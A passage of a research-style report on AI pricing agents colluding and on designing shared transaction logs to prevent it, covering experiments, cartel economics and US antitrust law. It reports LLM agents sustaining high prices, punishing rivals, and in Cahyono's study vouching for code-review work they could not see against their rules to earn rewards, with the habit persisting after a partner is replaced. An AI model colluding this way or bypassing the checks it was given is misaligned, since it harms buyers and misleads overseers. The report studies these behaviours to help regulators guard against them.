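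None of the trained language models discovered a harsher punishment, the price war, on its own. A price war would have stopped the rival from cheating for ten periods, which made it worth its cost. But each of the nine versions of Qwen3-0.6B tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn from it. When the researchers inserted price wars into a tenth of the model's answers to cheating, it learned to use them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those in its training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. An agent that ignores a cut from one price may punish a cut from another, so a test should try cuts from several prices and at different times.

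### What agents do with a fuller record

The trading-market result is the most directly relevant to a log. In this market, two traders know what an asset is worth, other people trade at random, and the price depends on everyone's combined orders. Tran and Yu told two Qwen3-8B agents to keep their orders small, at 0.35 times the difference between the asset's value and its average value, and to punish cheating by ordering 1.0 times that difference. Cheating would be most profitable at about 0.89 times the difference.

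In one version, each agent could see the other's orders and was instructed to punish the other if it had exceeded the agreed order by more than 0.2 in either of the last two periods. The most profitable form of cheating exceeds this limit unless the asset's value is exactly average. An agent that keeps to the agreement never exceeds it.

In the "flow only" version, the agents saw only the total of all orders, including the random ones. They had to punish if the last total was more than 1.0 above the agreed amount. The random orders have a standard deviation of 1, so they push the total over this limit about one time in six even when nobody cheats. Cheating raises the probability only to about one in three. Once both agents punish, their large orders push the total over the limit again about three times in five, so a false alarm often leads to more than one round of punishment.

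| What the agents saw | Response to cheating | Effect on the cheat's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's orders | 0.34 | No clear gain or loss |
| Only the total of all orders | 0.06, no different from zero | Gained about 70% of one period's competitive profit |

The agents that saw only the total also punished each other when nobody had cheated. Together they ordered 0.97 times the asset's value instead of the agreed 0.70. This is the same problem that causes price wars in Green and Porter's model. A record of each trader's orders removed the false alarms and made the response to real cheating much stronger. But the experiment changed both the record and the rule for punishing, so it did not measure the effect of the record alone.

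None of 24 tests found punishment among traders that had no instructions to punish, although a fuller record let them see each other's orders. Qwen3-8B instead competed harder when it could see its rival's orders. Over 100 periods, its total orders relative to the asset's value rose by 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 when it could not see them. Some of the human groups described earlier reacted the same way.

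Keppo and colleagues found the opposite in the pricing market, where prices fell when one of two agents could no longer see its rival's prices. With GPT-5-mini, prices fell from 57 to 42 per cent above the competitive level.

One of their runs suggests why. The agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other tried $1.65, got no reaction, and eventually settled at $1.55. Hiding the record from one agent may therefore have kept the two from finding a common high price, as well as made cheating safer. The researchers did not force either agent to cheat, so they cannot separate the two effects.

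A log may also influence prices just by showing a number. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to every prompt and tested 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B. Sixteen of them opened at exactly $1.34 in at least 97 per cent of sessions, and twelve then held that price almost throughout. None had opened at $1.34 before the line was added. When the researchers showed one version $1.70 instead, it charged about $1.70. These are very small models, but the result is a reason to test a log's summary figures, such as an average price, as well as its individual entries.

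### Patience, the number of sellers and mixed models

Keppo and colleagues found that two agents built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B charged the competitive price when both cared only about the current period. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one more than halved the increase in price. With GPT-5-mini, the increase also fell, from 57 to 36 per cent. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion for two patient GPT-5-mini agents, prices dropped almost to cost. They note that firms may have little incentive to add such an instruction.

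The competitive price falls as sellers join, so their results for larger groups look more worrying when compared with the competitive price for the same number of sellers instead of the two-seller price. Lee gives a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the same demand formula gives $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five.

| Patient agents | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Difference | Periods until prices settled |
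|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | Never in 1,000 |

Four agents therefore kept their price as far above the competitive level as two did, though they took much longer to settle. It is still unclear whether the agents were colluding. The three agents settled at $2, which is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. But that is also a round number and twice their cost, and Tran and Yu's trained pairs settled at $2 whether or not they would punish a price cut.

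Mixing different kinds of software had a larger effect. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices never settled. They ended 2 per cent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 per cent above if it was still learning. When a large language model was paired with a smaller one, the price was hardly lower, at 21 per cent above the competitive level, but took 458 periods to settle instead of 195.

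Lee mixed language models from four companies, using each company's cheapest version with as little reasoning as possible. Each agent could see all four sellers' prices for the last 20 periods. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The table gives the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers captured, where 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit.

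| Four sellers | Share of the gain from collusion | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT-5 nano sellers did badly because they charged too much, not because they competed. Their average price was $2.62, well above the monopoly price. Mixed markets as a group did not differ significantly from single-model markets. The fully mixed market did much worse than the average single-model market, but the difference is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Requiring competitors to use different models is an unreliable safeguard, since the combination of Gemini and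 Claude came closest to a full cartel's profits.

The most profitable models also seldom responded to price cuts. After the first 30 periods, Gemini lowered its price after 22 per cent of new undercuts and Claude after 18 per cent. Some of these undercuts were as small as a cent, and an agent that ignores those might still punish a 20 per cent cut. Lee did not force any cuts, so the high profits do not show that these models enforce a cartel. They are a good reason to run that test on them.

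### Collusion that outlasts a replaced partner

If agents collude, replacing one of them may not stop the collusion. Cahyono (2026) studied this in *Sticky Collusion*, using a task in which two agents check computer code and then accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has seen the complete log of its partner's checks. These logs run to at least 2,000 characters, but the agents can send only 200 in each of two rounds, so they should always reject. But they earn a reward for correctly judging whether the work was sound, so accepting usually earns them more.

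Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents accept anyway. Neither agent threatens punishment, so this resembles a shared bad habit more than a cartel. The experiment saved the histories of 45 pairs once the habit had formed, then restarted each pair from its saved history with one thing changed.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both still accept after a notice that rewards have ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
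| The remaining agent accepts a newcomer's work, without rewards | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Collusion returns within five rounds of a replacement, with rewards | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| The same for two new agents | 2 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without rewards, the newcomers never accepted, so the pair stopped colluding even though the remaining agent kept its habit. With rewards, the newcomers soon learned to accept, and for two of the three models this happened more often than between two new agents. Using a different model as the replacement did not prevent it.

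Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion every time, but erasing part of them, such as past messages or the reasons for earlier rewards, ended it in only one of nine cases. The newcomers in this experiment started without memory, but a shared log could give a new agent the whole history of its predecessor's dealings. Cahyono did not test whether a newcomer with that history would start colluding at once.

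A fuller record also fixed the problem. When Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and then gave one agent's partner faulty work, the first agent accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. Until then, the agents had been vouching for work they could not see. Price-fixing is different because the agents already have enough information about the harm they cause. Cahyono also tried a pricing market and an auction, but new agents in them did not start out competing, so there was no way to tell whether collusion had persisted or would have appeared anyway.

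### An experiment that would isolate the log

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a shared log. Keppo and colleagues always let at least one agent see its rival's prices, and Tran and Yu changed the punishment rule when they changed the record. In a better experiment, researchers would make four copies of a market in which the agents have been using the log. One agent would cut its price in two of the copies. The researchers would hide all new log entries from both agents in one copy with a price cut and one without. The invented figures below show what the results might look like.

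| | Rival's next price if nobody cuts | Rival's next price after a cut from $1.81 to $1.63 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log open | $1.81 | $1.63 | 18 cents |
| Log closed | $1.80 | $1.75 | 5 cents |

The log would account for 13 of the 18 cents. An agent may change its price just because the log has disappeared, so the test needs the copy with a closed log and no cut. Demand also has to vary at random, because if it were constant, an agent could learn to recognise a rival's price cut from its own sales, and the log would seem to make no difference.

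The four copies show whether agents need the log to punish, but not whether they needed it to start colluding. To test that, the researchers would have to run whole markets from the beginning, some with the log open to every agent and others with it closed to every agent. The runs should be long, because Keppo's groups of four took more than 500 periods to settle, and numerous, because Tran and Yu got different kinds of agent when they repeated identical training.

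An approver can use the same design to test the agents that will share a log, giving them their real instructions and trying price cuts of several sizes, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Releasing the log entries after different delays would show how old they must be before the agents stop punishing cuts. If the owners will not let the approver copy the deployed agents, the approver can run the same models in a replica of the market or compare the effects of price cuts across similar real markets, though the results will be less precise.

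The remedy depends on the result. If the agents punish cuts only when the log is open, the approver should restrict or delay access to it. If they punish just as strongly when it is closed, they are getting the information elsewhere, perhaps from public prices or their own sales, and restricting the log will not help. If they never punish but their prices are still high, the owners need to change the agents' instructions, training or model.

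## Choosing what the log holds, when it is released and who reads it

If agents use a log to punish price cuts, an approver can ask the log's designers to leave out some facts, combine others, delay their release or restrict who reads them. These changes can make price cuts harder to detect, but they also make the log less useful to honest users, and a cartel may find ways round them.

### What each kind of entry reveals

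A cartel benefits most from entries that show whether its members have kept to their agreement. A cartel that fixes prices needs transaction prices, while one that divides up sales needs quantities and customers' names. The OECD note treats plans for future prices as the most sensitive information, and operational facts such as logistics as generally lower risk.

| Entry | Use to a cartel | Cost to honest users of leaving it out | How leaving it out can fail |
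|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction price | Exposes any discount | Harder to settle a disputed bill | Sales figures still show who has gained customers |
| Quantity sold | Shows who has exceeded a quota | Harder to plan capacity | The number of entries reveals it |
| List price or surcharge | Sets a common starting point for negotiations | Harder for small buyers to compare sellers | Sellers announce it elsewhere |
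| Planned price or capacity | Lets members settle on a price before anyone buys | Harder to arrange joint work | Pending quotes reveal it |
| Failed delivery or fraud | Hints at sales, and at which customers to refuse | No warning about unreliable partners | Users share warnings privately, with no limits on what else they share |

A buyer and a seller may need a record of the price in case they later disagree about it, but their rivals do not. The buyer and seller can each keep a signed copy while the log holds only a hash. If the price alone were hashed, a rival's agent could quickly hash all 100,000 possible prices between one cent and $1,000 and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the price before hashing it prevents this.

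A log without prices can still help a cartel if it shows how much each member sells. In *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied markets where quantities are public and prices are secret, as in the vitamin and lysine cartels. In their model, punishments that hit every member equally cannot sustain collusion, but a cartel can survive if members that exceed their quotas compensate those that fall short. A log of quantities is therefore more dangerous if the same system lets competing agents pay each other.

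Plans can get into a log by accident, through pending quotes, scheduled price changes or an agent's own notes. A smart contract that automatically matches any lower price also reveals the seller's plan, because anyone who can read the code knows how the seller will respond. Designers can avoid most of this by recording only completed sales.

Even facts about customers' reliability can help a cartel. The OECD note describes a 2016 case in Colombia, where competing notebook suppliers held "credit committees" to discuss customers' debts and payment periods, along with their purchases and prices. The competition authority found that these meetings helped the suppliers align the terms they offered. A log that warns of bad debts should therefore leave out what each customer buys and on what terms.

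### How list prices can weaken buyers' bargaining

Harrington and Ye (2019), in *Collusion through Coordination of Announcements*, show how sellers can profit by coordinating list prices even in markets where almost everyone negotiates a discount. In their model, buyers treat a high list price as a sign of high costs and bargain less hard.

Suppose a buyer values a machine part at $100, approaches one of two sellers and makes a single offer. A low-cost seller's cost is equally likely to be any value from $20 to $80, and a high-cost seller's any value from $60 to $100. A higher offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the buyer a smaller gain. The best offer is halfway between the seller's lowest possible cost and $100, which is $60 for a low-cost seller and $80 for a high-cost one.

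When the sellers compete, their list prices can accurately reflect their costs. A low-cost seller posts a low list price because that attracts more buyers, even though those buyers offer less. A high-cost seller posts a high list price because it cannot profit from offers of $60.

Now suppose both sellers agree to always post the high list price. If half of all sellers have low costs, and buyers think there is a one-in-ten chance of collusion, a buyer's best offer is about $78. A low-cost seller then earns about $28 on average from each buyer who approaches it, compared with $13 when the offer is $60. The sellers have not agreed on what to charge, and each still accepts any offer above its cost.

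Removing transaction prices from a log would not stop this kind of collusion, because the sellers only need to check each other's list prices. Negotiating with every seller protects buyers better. If every buyer in the model approaches both sellers, buyers can no longer infer anything about costs from list prices, so the sellers gain nothing by coordinating them. AI purchasing agents could make such negotiation easy.

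In the model, buyers trade once and know nothing of past sales, whereas industrial buyers return and learn. Collusion can also raise total welfare, because although higher offers cost buyers money, sellers refuse fewer of them.

Cartels have coordinated only part of the price customers paid. Harrington and Ye describe more than 40 air cargo companies that coordinated fuel surcharges from late 1999 to early 2006, when the surcharge rose from as little as 4 cents a kilogram to 72 cents. The companies paid about $3 billion in fines and more than $1.2 billion in damages. But an American appeals court doubted that fibreglass insulation makers could have fixed prices through their price lists, because discounts were so common. These cases suggest that list prices and surcharges can matter, but they do not show that buyers' beliefs about costs were the reason.

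### Sharing a price before anyone buys

Exchanging prices can also raise them when sellers cannot punish each other later. *The Anticompetitiveness of a Private Information Exchange of Prices* (Harrington, 2022) studies sellers that privately show each other a price and can then change it, at some cost, before buyers see it.

Suppose two truck makers each choose a high or a low price.

| | Rival's final price is high | Rival's final price is low |
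|---|---|---|
| Own final price is high | $10 million | $3 million |
| Own final price is low | $12 million | $7 million |

Without an exchange, each makes more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, so both end up with $7 million. Now suppose they share their prices first, and changing a price afterwards costs $3 million because managers have to reopen a decision that several departments have approved. If both have chosen the high price, neither cuts it, because cutting would gain $2 million and cost $3 million. If only one has chosen the high price, it switches to the low one, because switching gains $4 million and costs $3 million. A maker that starts low therefore ends up with $7 million instead of $12 million, and both do better by starting high.

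This works only if changing a price costs between $2 million and $4 million. If it costs less, each seller would undercut the other after the exchange, and if it costs more, neither would respond to a low price. When sellers can choose from many prices, Harrington finds that even a small cost of changing them can raise prices a little, and that a moderate cost does the most harm. In a numerical example with identical products, list prices can reach 90 per cent above the competitive level. By the same formula, the maximum is 8 per cent if a rival's price affects a seller's sales half as strongly as the seller's own price does.

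The low price can still be the outcome, so an exchange does not necessarily raise prices. The theory has influenced litigation over a European cartel whose members shared truck list prices. Harrington reports that a Dutch court quoted the theory widely in 2021 when it found that truck buyers had suffered harm. Harrington was an expert for the claimants in the Dutch and German cases.

Harrington thinks the theory does not apply where executives would struggle to change prices that an algorithm sets. It also applies only weakly if an agent can change its own price freely. The danger arises between these cases, for example when an agent needs its owner's approval for each change. A log that nobody can falsify may strengthen the effect, because without one, a seller might show its rivals a false price.

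Harrington proposes banning competitors from privately sharing prices for future sales. A log of completed sales mostly satisfies this rule, but if a seller revises its prices only once a year, the first sale it records after a revision reveals its prices for the rest of the year.

### Why totals can expose a cheat

Designers can release total sales instead of each seller's. With two sellers, as in the titanium sponge case, each can still work out the other's sales by subtracting its own from the total. If the total is 170 and one sold 70, the other sold 100. With more sellers, the same subtraction gives only the rivals' combined sales.

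Suppose each seller usually sells 100 units a week and its sales typically vary by about 20, independently of other sellers' sales. One seller then cuts its price and sells 50 more units to new customers. The table shows what another seller learns from the total.

| Sellers | Rivals' usual combined sales | Their combined sales after the price cut | Typical variation from the rivals that did not cut |
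|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 150 | None |
| 3 | 200 | 250 | 20 |
| 4 | 300 | 350 | 28 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 60 |

With eleven sellers, random variation could easily hide the extra 50 units. But sellers can undo this protection by pooling their sales figures. If three out of four do so, they can work out the fourth's sales from the total. Overlapping totals can also reveal weekly figures. If a log publishes a four-week total every week, the change from one total to the next is the newest week's sales minus those of the week that dropped out. A reader who knows the older week's sales can calculate the newest week's.

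Totals are even more revealing when one seller's random gain is another's loss, because these changes cancel out in the total. Awaya and Krishna's *Information exchange in cartels* (2020) uses this fact to show that total sales can support almost perfect collusion.

Suppose four sellers each usually sell 100 units. Customers often switch between them for no particular reason, so each seller's sales vary by about 30, but the total varies by only 5. One seller secretly cuts its price and sells 40 more units, 25 of them to its rivals' customers and 15 to new ones. Each rival loses about 8 units, well within its normal variation. The total rises by 15, from 400 to 415, which is three times its normal variation.

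If the sellers start a price war whenever the total exceeds 410, they respond to this cut 84 per cent of the time and start a war by mistake in about 2 per cent of weeks (assuming the variation follows a bell curve). A rival that watched only its own sales and accepted the same rate of mistakes would detect the cut 4 per cent of the time.

The sellers in this example do not need to know who cheated, because a price war hurts all of them, including the cheat. Totals can therefore support collusion, although many economists thought they were safe because they do not show who cheated. Awaya and Krishna prove that in some markets sellers earn little from collusion if they see only their own sales, but can earn nearly a monopolist's profit if they also see an accurate total. *Collusion and Information Exchange* (Awaya, 2019) concludes that both individual and total figures can harm competition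 in some circumstances.

The method works badly if demand across the whole market is erratic, or if price cuts attract only rivals' customers and leave the total unchanged. Even then, each seller can use the total to calculate its market share, and so tell a week when the whole market was slow from one when it lost customers to a rival.

The total also has to be accurate, but a firm that cheats would want to under-report its sales. Awaya and Krishna note that the lysine cartel had a Swiss consulting firm audit its members' figures, and that the cartel for sorbates (food preservatives) checked reported sales against export statistics. A log of sales that customers have signed would make such checks unnecessary.

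For honest users, a total is often enough to plan capacity, but it cannot tell a buyer which seller is reliable.

### Releasing entries late

Delaying the log's release makes a cartel harder to sustain because a seller that cheats has more time before its rivals respond. The delay needed depends on the sellers' patience. Four sellers of identical goods with a weekly discount factor δ of 0.948 can sustain a cartel with a lag of up to five weeks, so a six-week delay would break it up if they had no other source of information. If they discount only for interest at 10 per cent a year, they can sustain it with a lag of about three years. The Danish concrete figures were about three months old when published, and prices still rose.

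Releasing entries in batches does more to undermine collusion than the average delay suggests, because a seller can choose when to start cheating. If the log publishes each quarter's sales four weeks after the quarter ends, a seller that cuts its price in the first week has 17 weeks before the figures appear.

Delay harms honest users most when the entries are warnings. A fraudulent agent could keep taking orders for those 17 weeks. Designers should therefore set a separate delay for each kind of entry, with short delays for warnings and long ones for sales.

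A cartel can partly undo a delay if its members tell each other their sales early. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, shows that these reports can help when reliable figures arrive later, even though nobody can check the reports at the time.

Spector's model has at least three sellers with secret prices. Each seller's true sales become public one period late. Sometimes all buyers happen to prefer the same seller, and sometimes no buyers come, so a seller without sales cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it.

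The cartel asks its members to report their sales at the end of each period. A seller that reports taking the whole market must stay out of it for several periods to let the others catch up.

- It can lie about its sales. The true figures expose the lie one period later, and a price war follows.
- It can report its sales truthfully and pretend that it was lucky. It then has to stay out of the market, and if it does not, the true figures expose it.

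Either way, a cheat can profit for at most three periods, not counting periods with no buyers. Without the reports, it can often profit for four. A seller that made all the sales by luck may not know it did until the true figures appear, so its rivals must wait longer before they can expect it to step back.

Early reports lower the required δ only modestly. With four sellers, and in the limiting case where lucky streaks and empty periods are very rare, full monopoly pricing requires a δ of at least 0.931 without reports, while about 0.911 is enough with reports under Spector's conditions. The result also assumes that all sellers follow the same rule and cannot pay each other. If sellers could make such payments, they could settle any imbalance once the true figures arrived, without early reports.

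Some real cartels worked similarly. Members of the citric acid cartel reported their sales every month, and accountants later audited the figures. Spector also notes that Awaya and Krishna showed in 2016 that early reports can raise a cartel's profits even if the true figures never become public.

A delayed log could therefore provide the later check that makes early reports believable. Removing free-text fields stops agents from sending those reports through the log, though they may have other channels. Delaying the log and limiting it to totals may not prevent collusion either, because Spector's scheme still works if the late figures show only total sales.

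### Letting sellers, buyers or only an auditor read the log

A log that only sellers can read gives a cartel the information it needs without helping buyers compare sellers. Shutting out one seller is a poor compromise, since margins rose in Melbourne after Coles lost access to its rivals' prices. If sellers' access is the problem, all sellers should lose it at the same time.

Opening the log to buyers helps if they can use it to choose between current offers. Harrington cites a model by Myatt and Ronayne (2019) in which buyers can pay less on average if sellers know each other's list prices before they set their final ones. But sellers could achieve the same result by publishing their list prices, so the model does not justify a private exchange. However, *Using List Prices to Collude or to Compete?* (2024) finds that when suppliers sell to both small and large buyers, public list prices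 can help them extend collusion from the small buyers to the large ones.

Buyers may also object to sharing their own terms, and a seller has more reason to refuse a discount if it knows other customers will see it. Sellers can get into a log meant for buyers by setting up their own purchasing agents, so designers should assume that sellers can see whatever a buyer can download in bulk. A log is harder to misuse if buyers can only query it about one intended purchase at a time.

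If only an auditor can read the log, a cartel gets no help from it. Honest users can still rely on it to settle disputes, but they cannot look up a stranger's record before dealing with that stranger. The auditor would have to look up records for them, which would make it a record-keeper as well.

### Separating record-keepers from sellers

Because sellers that help to verify a blockchain's entries learn about each other's business, Cong and He suggest separating the record-keepers from the users.

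Users now have to trust an outsider, which a shared ledger was supposed to make unnecessary. They can at least check that the record-keeper has not altered their own entries. In the system of paired hashes described earlier, a seller needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that its entry is among a million others, without seeing the other entries. But the number of hashes reveals the rough size of the log, so the record-keeper should add dummy entries.

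The record-keeper may also have reasons to help the sellers. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, the shared pricing algorithm that hides high demand can raise the sellers' profit further if it has more accurate information about demand. In one version of the model, the rule that would serve buyers best would instead have the algorithm reveal only whether demand was above or below a certain level, and high demand would set off a price war.

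Sugaya and Wolitzky relate their model to RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, but caution that the company may not be trying to maximise its clients' joint profit. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024. A clearer example is AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm that the European Commission prosecuted for helping to run several cartels. A record-keeper is therefore not safe just because it is an independent company. Someone other than the sellers should decide what it discloses, its fee should not depend on their sales or profits, and it should not give them pricing advice.

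Separation also leaves agents free to learn from their own results. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, study algorithms that see only what each of their possible actions would have earned. They call information valuable if a player earns more by using it than it could by always taking the same action. They prove that for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which valuable information always arises, even though the players never communicate.

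Hartline and colleagues conclude that rules against all implicit exchange of information are incompatible with this kind of learning. Their proof does not show that prices would rise, and they cite other research in which learning algorithms reach competitive prices in some markets. The proof does imply that a log's designers can limit what the log adds by removing fields, but cannot guarantee that agents learn nothing from each other.

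### A worked design for four delivery firms

The following design is an illustration with invented figures. Four firms deliver parcels for online shops in one city. Each has an AI agent that negotiates prices with the shops and plans deliveries. The firms compete, but they also pass parcels to one another when a van breaks down.

Their agents need to check two things, neither of which requires a price. Before a driver sets out, the agent checks whether other deliveries to the address have failed, perhaps because of a locked gate. Before it passes a parcel to another firm, it checks how reliable that firm is.

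The simplest log would list every failed delivery with the date and the firm's name. Suppose each firm delivers 10,000 parcels a week and 2 per cent of deliveries fail. Each firm has about 200 failures a week, and this number typically varies by about 14 by chance. If one firm cuts its price and delivers 20 per cent more parcels, its failures rise to about 240. An increase that large would happen by chance in only about one week in 400, so its rivals would have good reason to suspect a price cut. A log of failures can therefore help enforce a cartel even if it contains no prices or sales figures.

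A safer design sends the full entries to an independent record-keeper and gives the firms only what they need.

| Information | What the record-keeper holds | What the firms' agents see | When they see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems at an address | Address, date, firm, parcel number and a cause from a fixed list | The cause, without the firm or date | Within an hour, for 30 days |
| Each firm's reliability | Its numbers of deliveries and failures | Whether under 3 per cent, 3 to 6 per cent or over 6 per cent of deliveries failed | Four weeks after the end of each quarter |
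| The firm's own entries | The full entry | The full entry | At once |
| Prices, shops' names, spare capacity and planned routes | Nothing | Nothing | Never |

The reliability figures cover the whole city and all types of parcel. They are grouped into three wide bands because an exact rate could reveal that a firm had taken on more parcels than its vans could handle. A firm that gains 20 per cent more business and still fails to deliver 2 per cent of its parcels stays in the same band. Online shops can see the bands at the same time as the firms because they need to choose a reliable carrier.

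An agent can ask about an address only if it holds a parcel for that address, and only once for each parcel. Without this limit, it could ask about every address in the city and count its rivals' failures.

The warnings still leak some information. Suppose the city has 200,000 addresses, failures are spread evenly among them, and the agent receives warnings only about other firms' failures. Each agent makes 10,000 enquiries a week and gets about 129 warnings. If one rival gains 2,000 parcels a week, a third of them from each of the other three firms, the three rivals together deliver about 2 per cent more, which adds about three warnings per 10,000 enquiries. Chance alone typically moves the number by 11, so a single week's warnings would reveal very little.

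The city pays the record-keeper a fixed fee and approves any change to what the record-keeper discloses. An outside auditor can read every entry. Each firm has two weeks to dispute an entry about itself, and the record-keeper checks a random sample of entries with the people who were due to receive the parcels. These checks also make it harder for a firm to send its rivals coded messages by recording failures that never happened.

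The design has drawbacks for honest users. If a firm's failure rate jumps from 2 to 5 per cent four weeks before a quarter ends, its average for that quarter is only about 2.9 per cent, so it keeps its good rating until the next quarter's figures appear, 21 weeks after the jump. Other firms should therefore pass a firm only a few parcels at a time until they have seen how it performs. The log also contains no prices, so the auditor has to get them from the shops to investigate collusion.

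Before the log opens, an analyst should estimate each firm's weekly deliveries from what its rivals already know, then again after adding everything the log would show those rivals. If the log makes the estimates noticeably more accurate, the record-keeper should widen the bands or stop naming the firms. The approver should also repeat the forced-deviation test with the log open and closed, because agents may find patterns in the warnings that the analyst has missed.

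## Checking the log against competition law

Whether a log is legal under competition law depends mainly on what the agents' owners did together and what information passed between them, so limiting what the log holds does not settle the question.

The rules are easiest to compare using a single example. Suppose the four delivery firms had built a cruder log than the one in the previous section, in which each firm's agent recorded every evening what it had charged each online shop that day. By morning, all four agents could read every entry, including the names of the firm and the shop, but the shops could read none. The firms deliver nearly all the city's parcels, and their owners have never discussed what to charge.

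### When sharing information is an offence in itself

According to the OECD note, authorities may treat an information exchange as part of a cartel, as part of a lawful joint project, or as an offence in its own right.

In a cartel case, an exchange of information helps to prove that competitors agreed on something else, such as a price. Executives of three Japanese shutter makers met on 5 March 2008 and told each other about their steel costs and pricing intentions. They signed nothing, but all three companies then raised prices by about 10 per cent. The companies argued that the conversation had been too general to count as a meeting of minds. In 2023 the Tokyo High Court rejected this argument and inferred an agreement from what the executives had said, what their companies did next, and the fact that the companies were already rigging bids together.

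Competitors in a joint project may share only the information the project needs. The delivery firms pass parcels to each other, so they have a reason to share delivery problems and reliability. They have no such reason to share prices, and they would have to show one to justify doing so.

The price log could still be unlawful by itself. The OECD's review found at least ten cases of this kind, mostly in the European Union.

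These cases matter for AI agents because tacit collusion is often lawful. EU law allows a firm to adapt to what its competitors do, and American courts do not treat similar prices alone as proof of an agreement. If the headphone shops' agents watch each other's websites and learn to stay at $90, an authority may have no case, even though buyers are paying too much. But if the owners set up a log, they have agreed to share information, and that may be the only agreement an authority can find.

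### How American courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are unlawful per se, which means courts condemn them without asking whether they did any harm. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, by studying the market and weighing harm against benefits. The Supreme Court took almost sixty years to make clear that the rule of reason applies to information exchanges.

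In *American Column and Lumber* (1921), 365 hardwood producers sent their trade association daily reports of their sales. The association circulated the details among its members and warned them against producing too much. The Court found this unlawful, although the producers had made no specific agreement on prices.

Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court allowed another association to circulate average costs, freight rates and figures on past sales. The association did not reveal which member had made which sale. Its members did not discuss future prices, and most buyers could read the figures in trade journals.

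*Container* (1969) is the closest of these cases to the price log. Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes supplied about 90 per cent of the market in the south-eastern United States. They asked one another what they had last charged or quoted particular customers, and a rival usually answered because it expected the same in return. None had promised to stick to a price, and prices had been falling. The Court still found a violation because it concluded that the exchange had kept prices within a narrow range. The price log would give the delivery firms the same information without anyone having to ask.

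The Court ruled in *Gypsum* (1978) that price exchanges are not all unlawful per se, although some lawyers read *Container* as making them so. *Gypsum* was a criminal case about plasterboard makers who phoned each other to check what they were offering customers. The Court accepted that exchanging prices can make a market more efficient, so judges have to consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged. It also warned that exchanges of current prices are the most likely to do harm.

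*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) applied this approach to employers. An Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil companies had held down salaries by sharing detailed pay data, partly through a consultant. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed after considering how recent and specific the data were, whether employees could see them, and whether the companies met to discuss them. The consultant had combined some of the figures, but Mondaq's *DOJ Serves Up a Statement of Interest With a Side of Fries* notes that some of these combined figures covered as few as three competitors.

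The price log does badly on most of these tests. Its entries are only a day old and name the firm and the customer, buyers cannot see them, and only four firms supply the market. Under the rule of reason, a shop that sued would still have to prove harm to competition. *Container* shows how a court might infer that harm from the exchange of prices and the structure of the market, without evidence of an agreement to fix prices.

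### The end of the American safe harbours

For years, companies relied on a safe harbour that the authorities wrote for health care in 1996. It set out conditions under which the authorities would normally leave an exchange alone. An independent party had to collect the data, which had to be at least three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter of it. The four delivery firms would have been too few to qualify.

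The Justice Department withdrew this guidance in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, did the same in July. In December 2024 both agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The withdrawals did not change the law that courts apply, but companies lost a simple way to predict whether the government would object.

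The department explained its current view on 27 February 2026 in a lawsuit about frozen potatoes. Four producers with 97 to 98 per cent of the market had allegedly sent weekly sales figures to a data platform called PotatoTrack. Each got back a report that showed its figures beside those of the other three. The producers asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that they had never agreed to share information with each other and that the reports contained only old, combined and anonymous data.

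The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) rejects both arguments as general rules. The department said that firms act together if each provides information expecting the others to do the same, and that courts should examine the facts of each exchange rather than presume that combined or historical data are harmless. It took no position on whether the court should dismiss the case.

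This is an argument to a court, not a ruling, so judges need not follow it. But it is consistent with the earlier finding that even totals can expose a price cut. An approver should not assume that an American court will accept a log just because the log combines or delays its entries.

### The European Union's stricter treatment of prices

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. An authority needs evidence about the market to show that the cooperation restricted competition by effect. If the cooperation is harmful enough by its nature, the authority can instead treat it as a restriction by object, without proving any effect.

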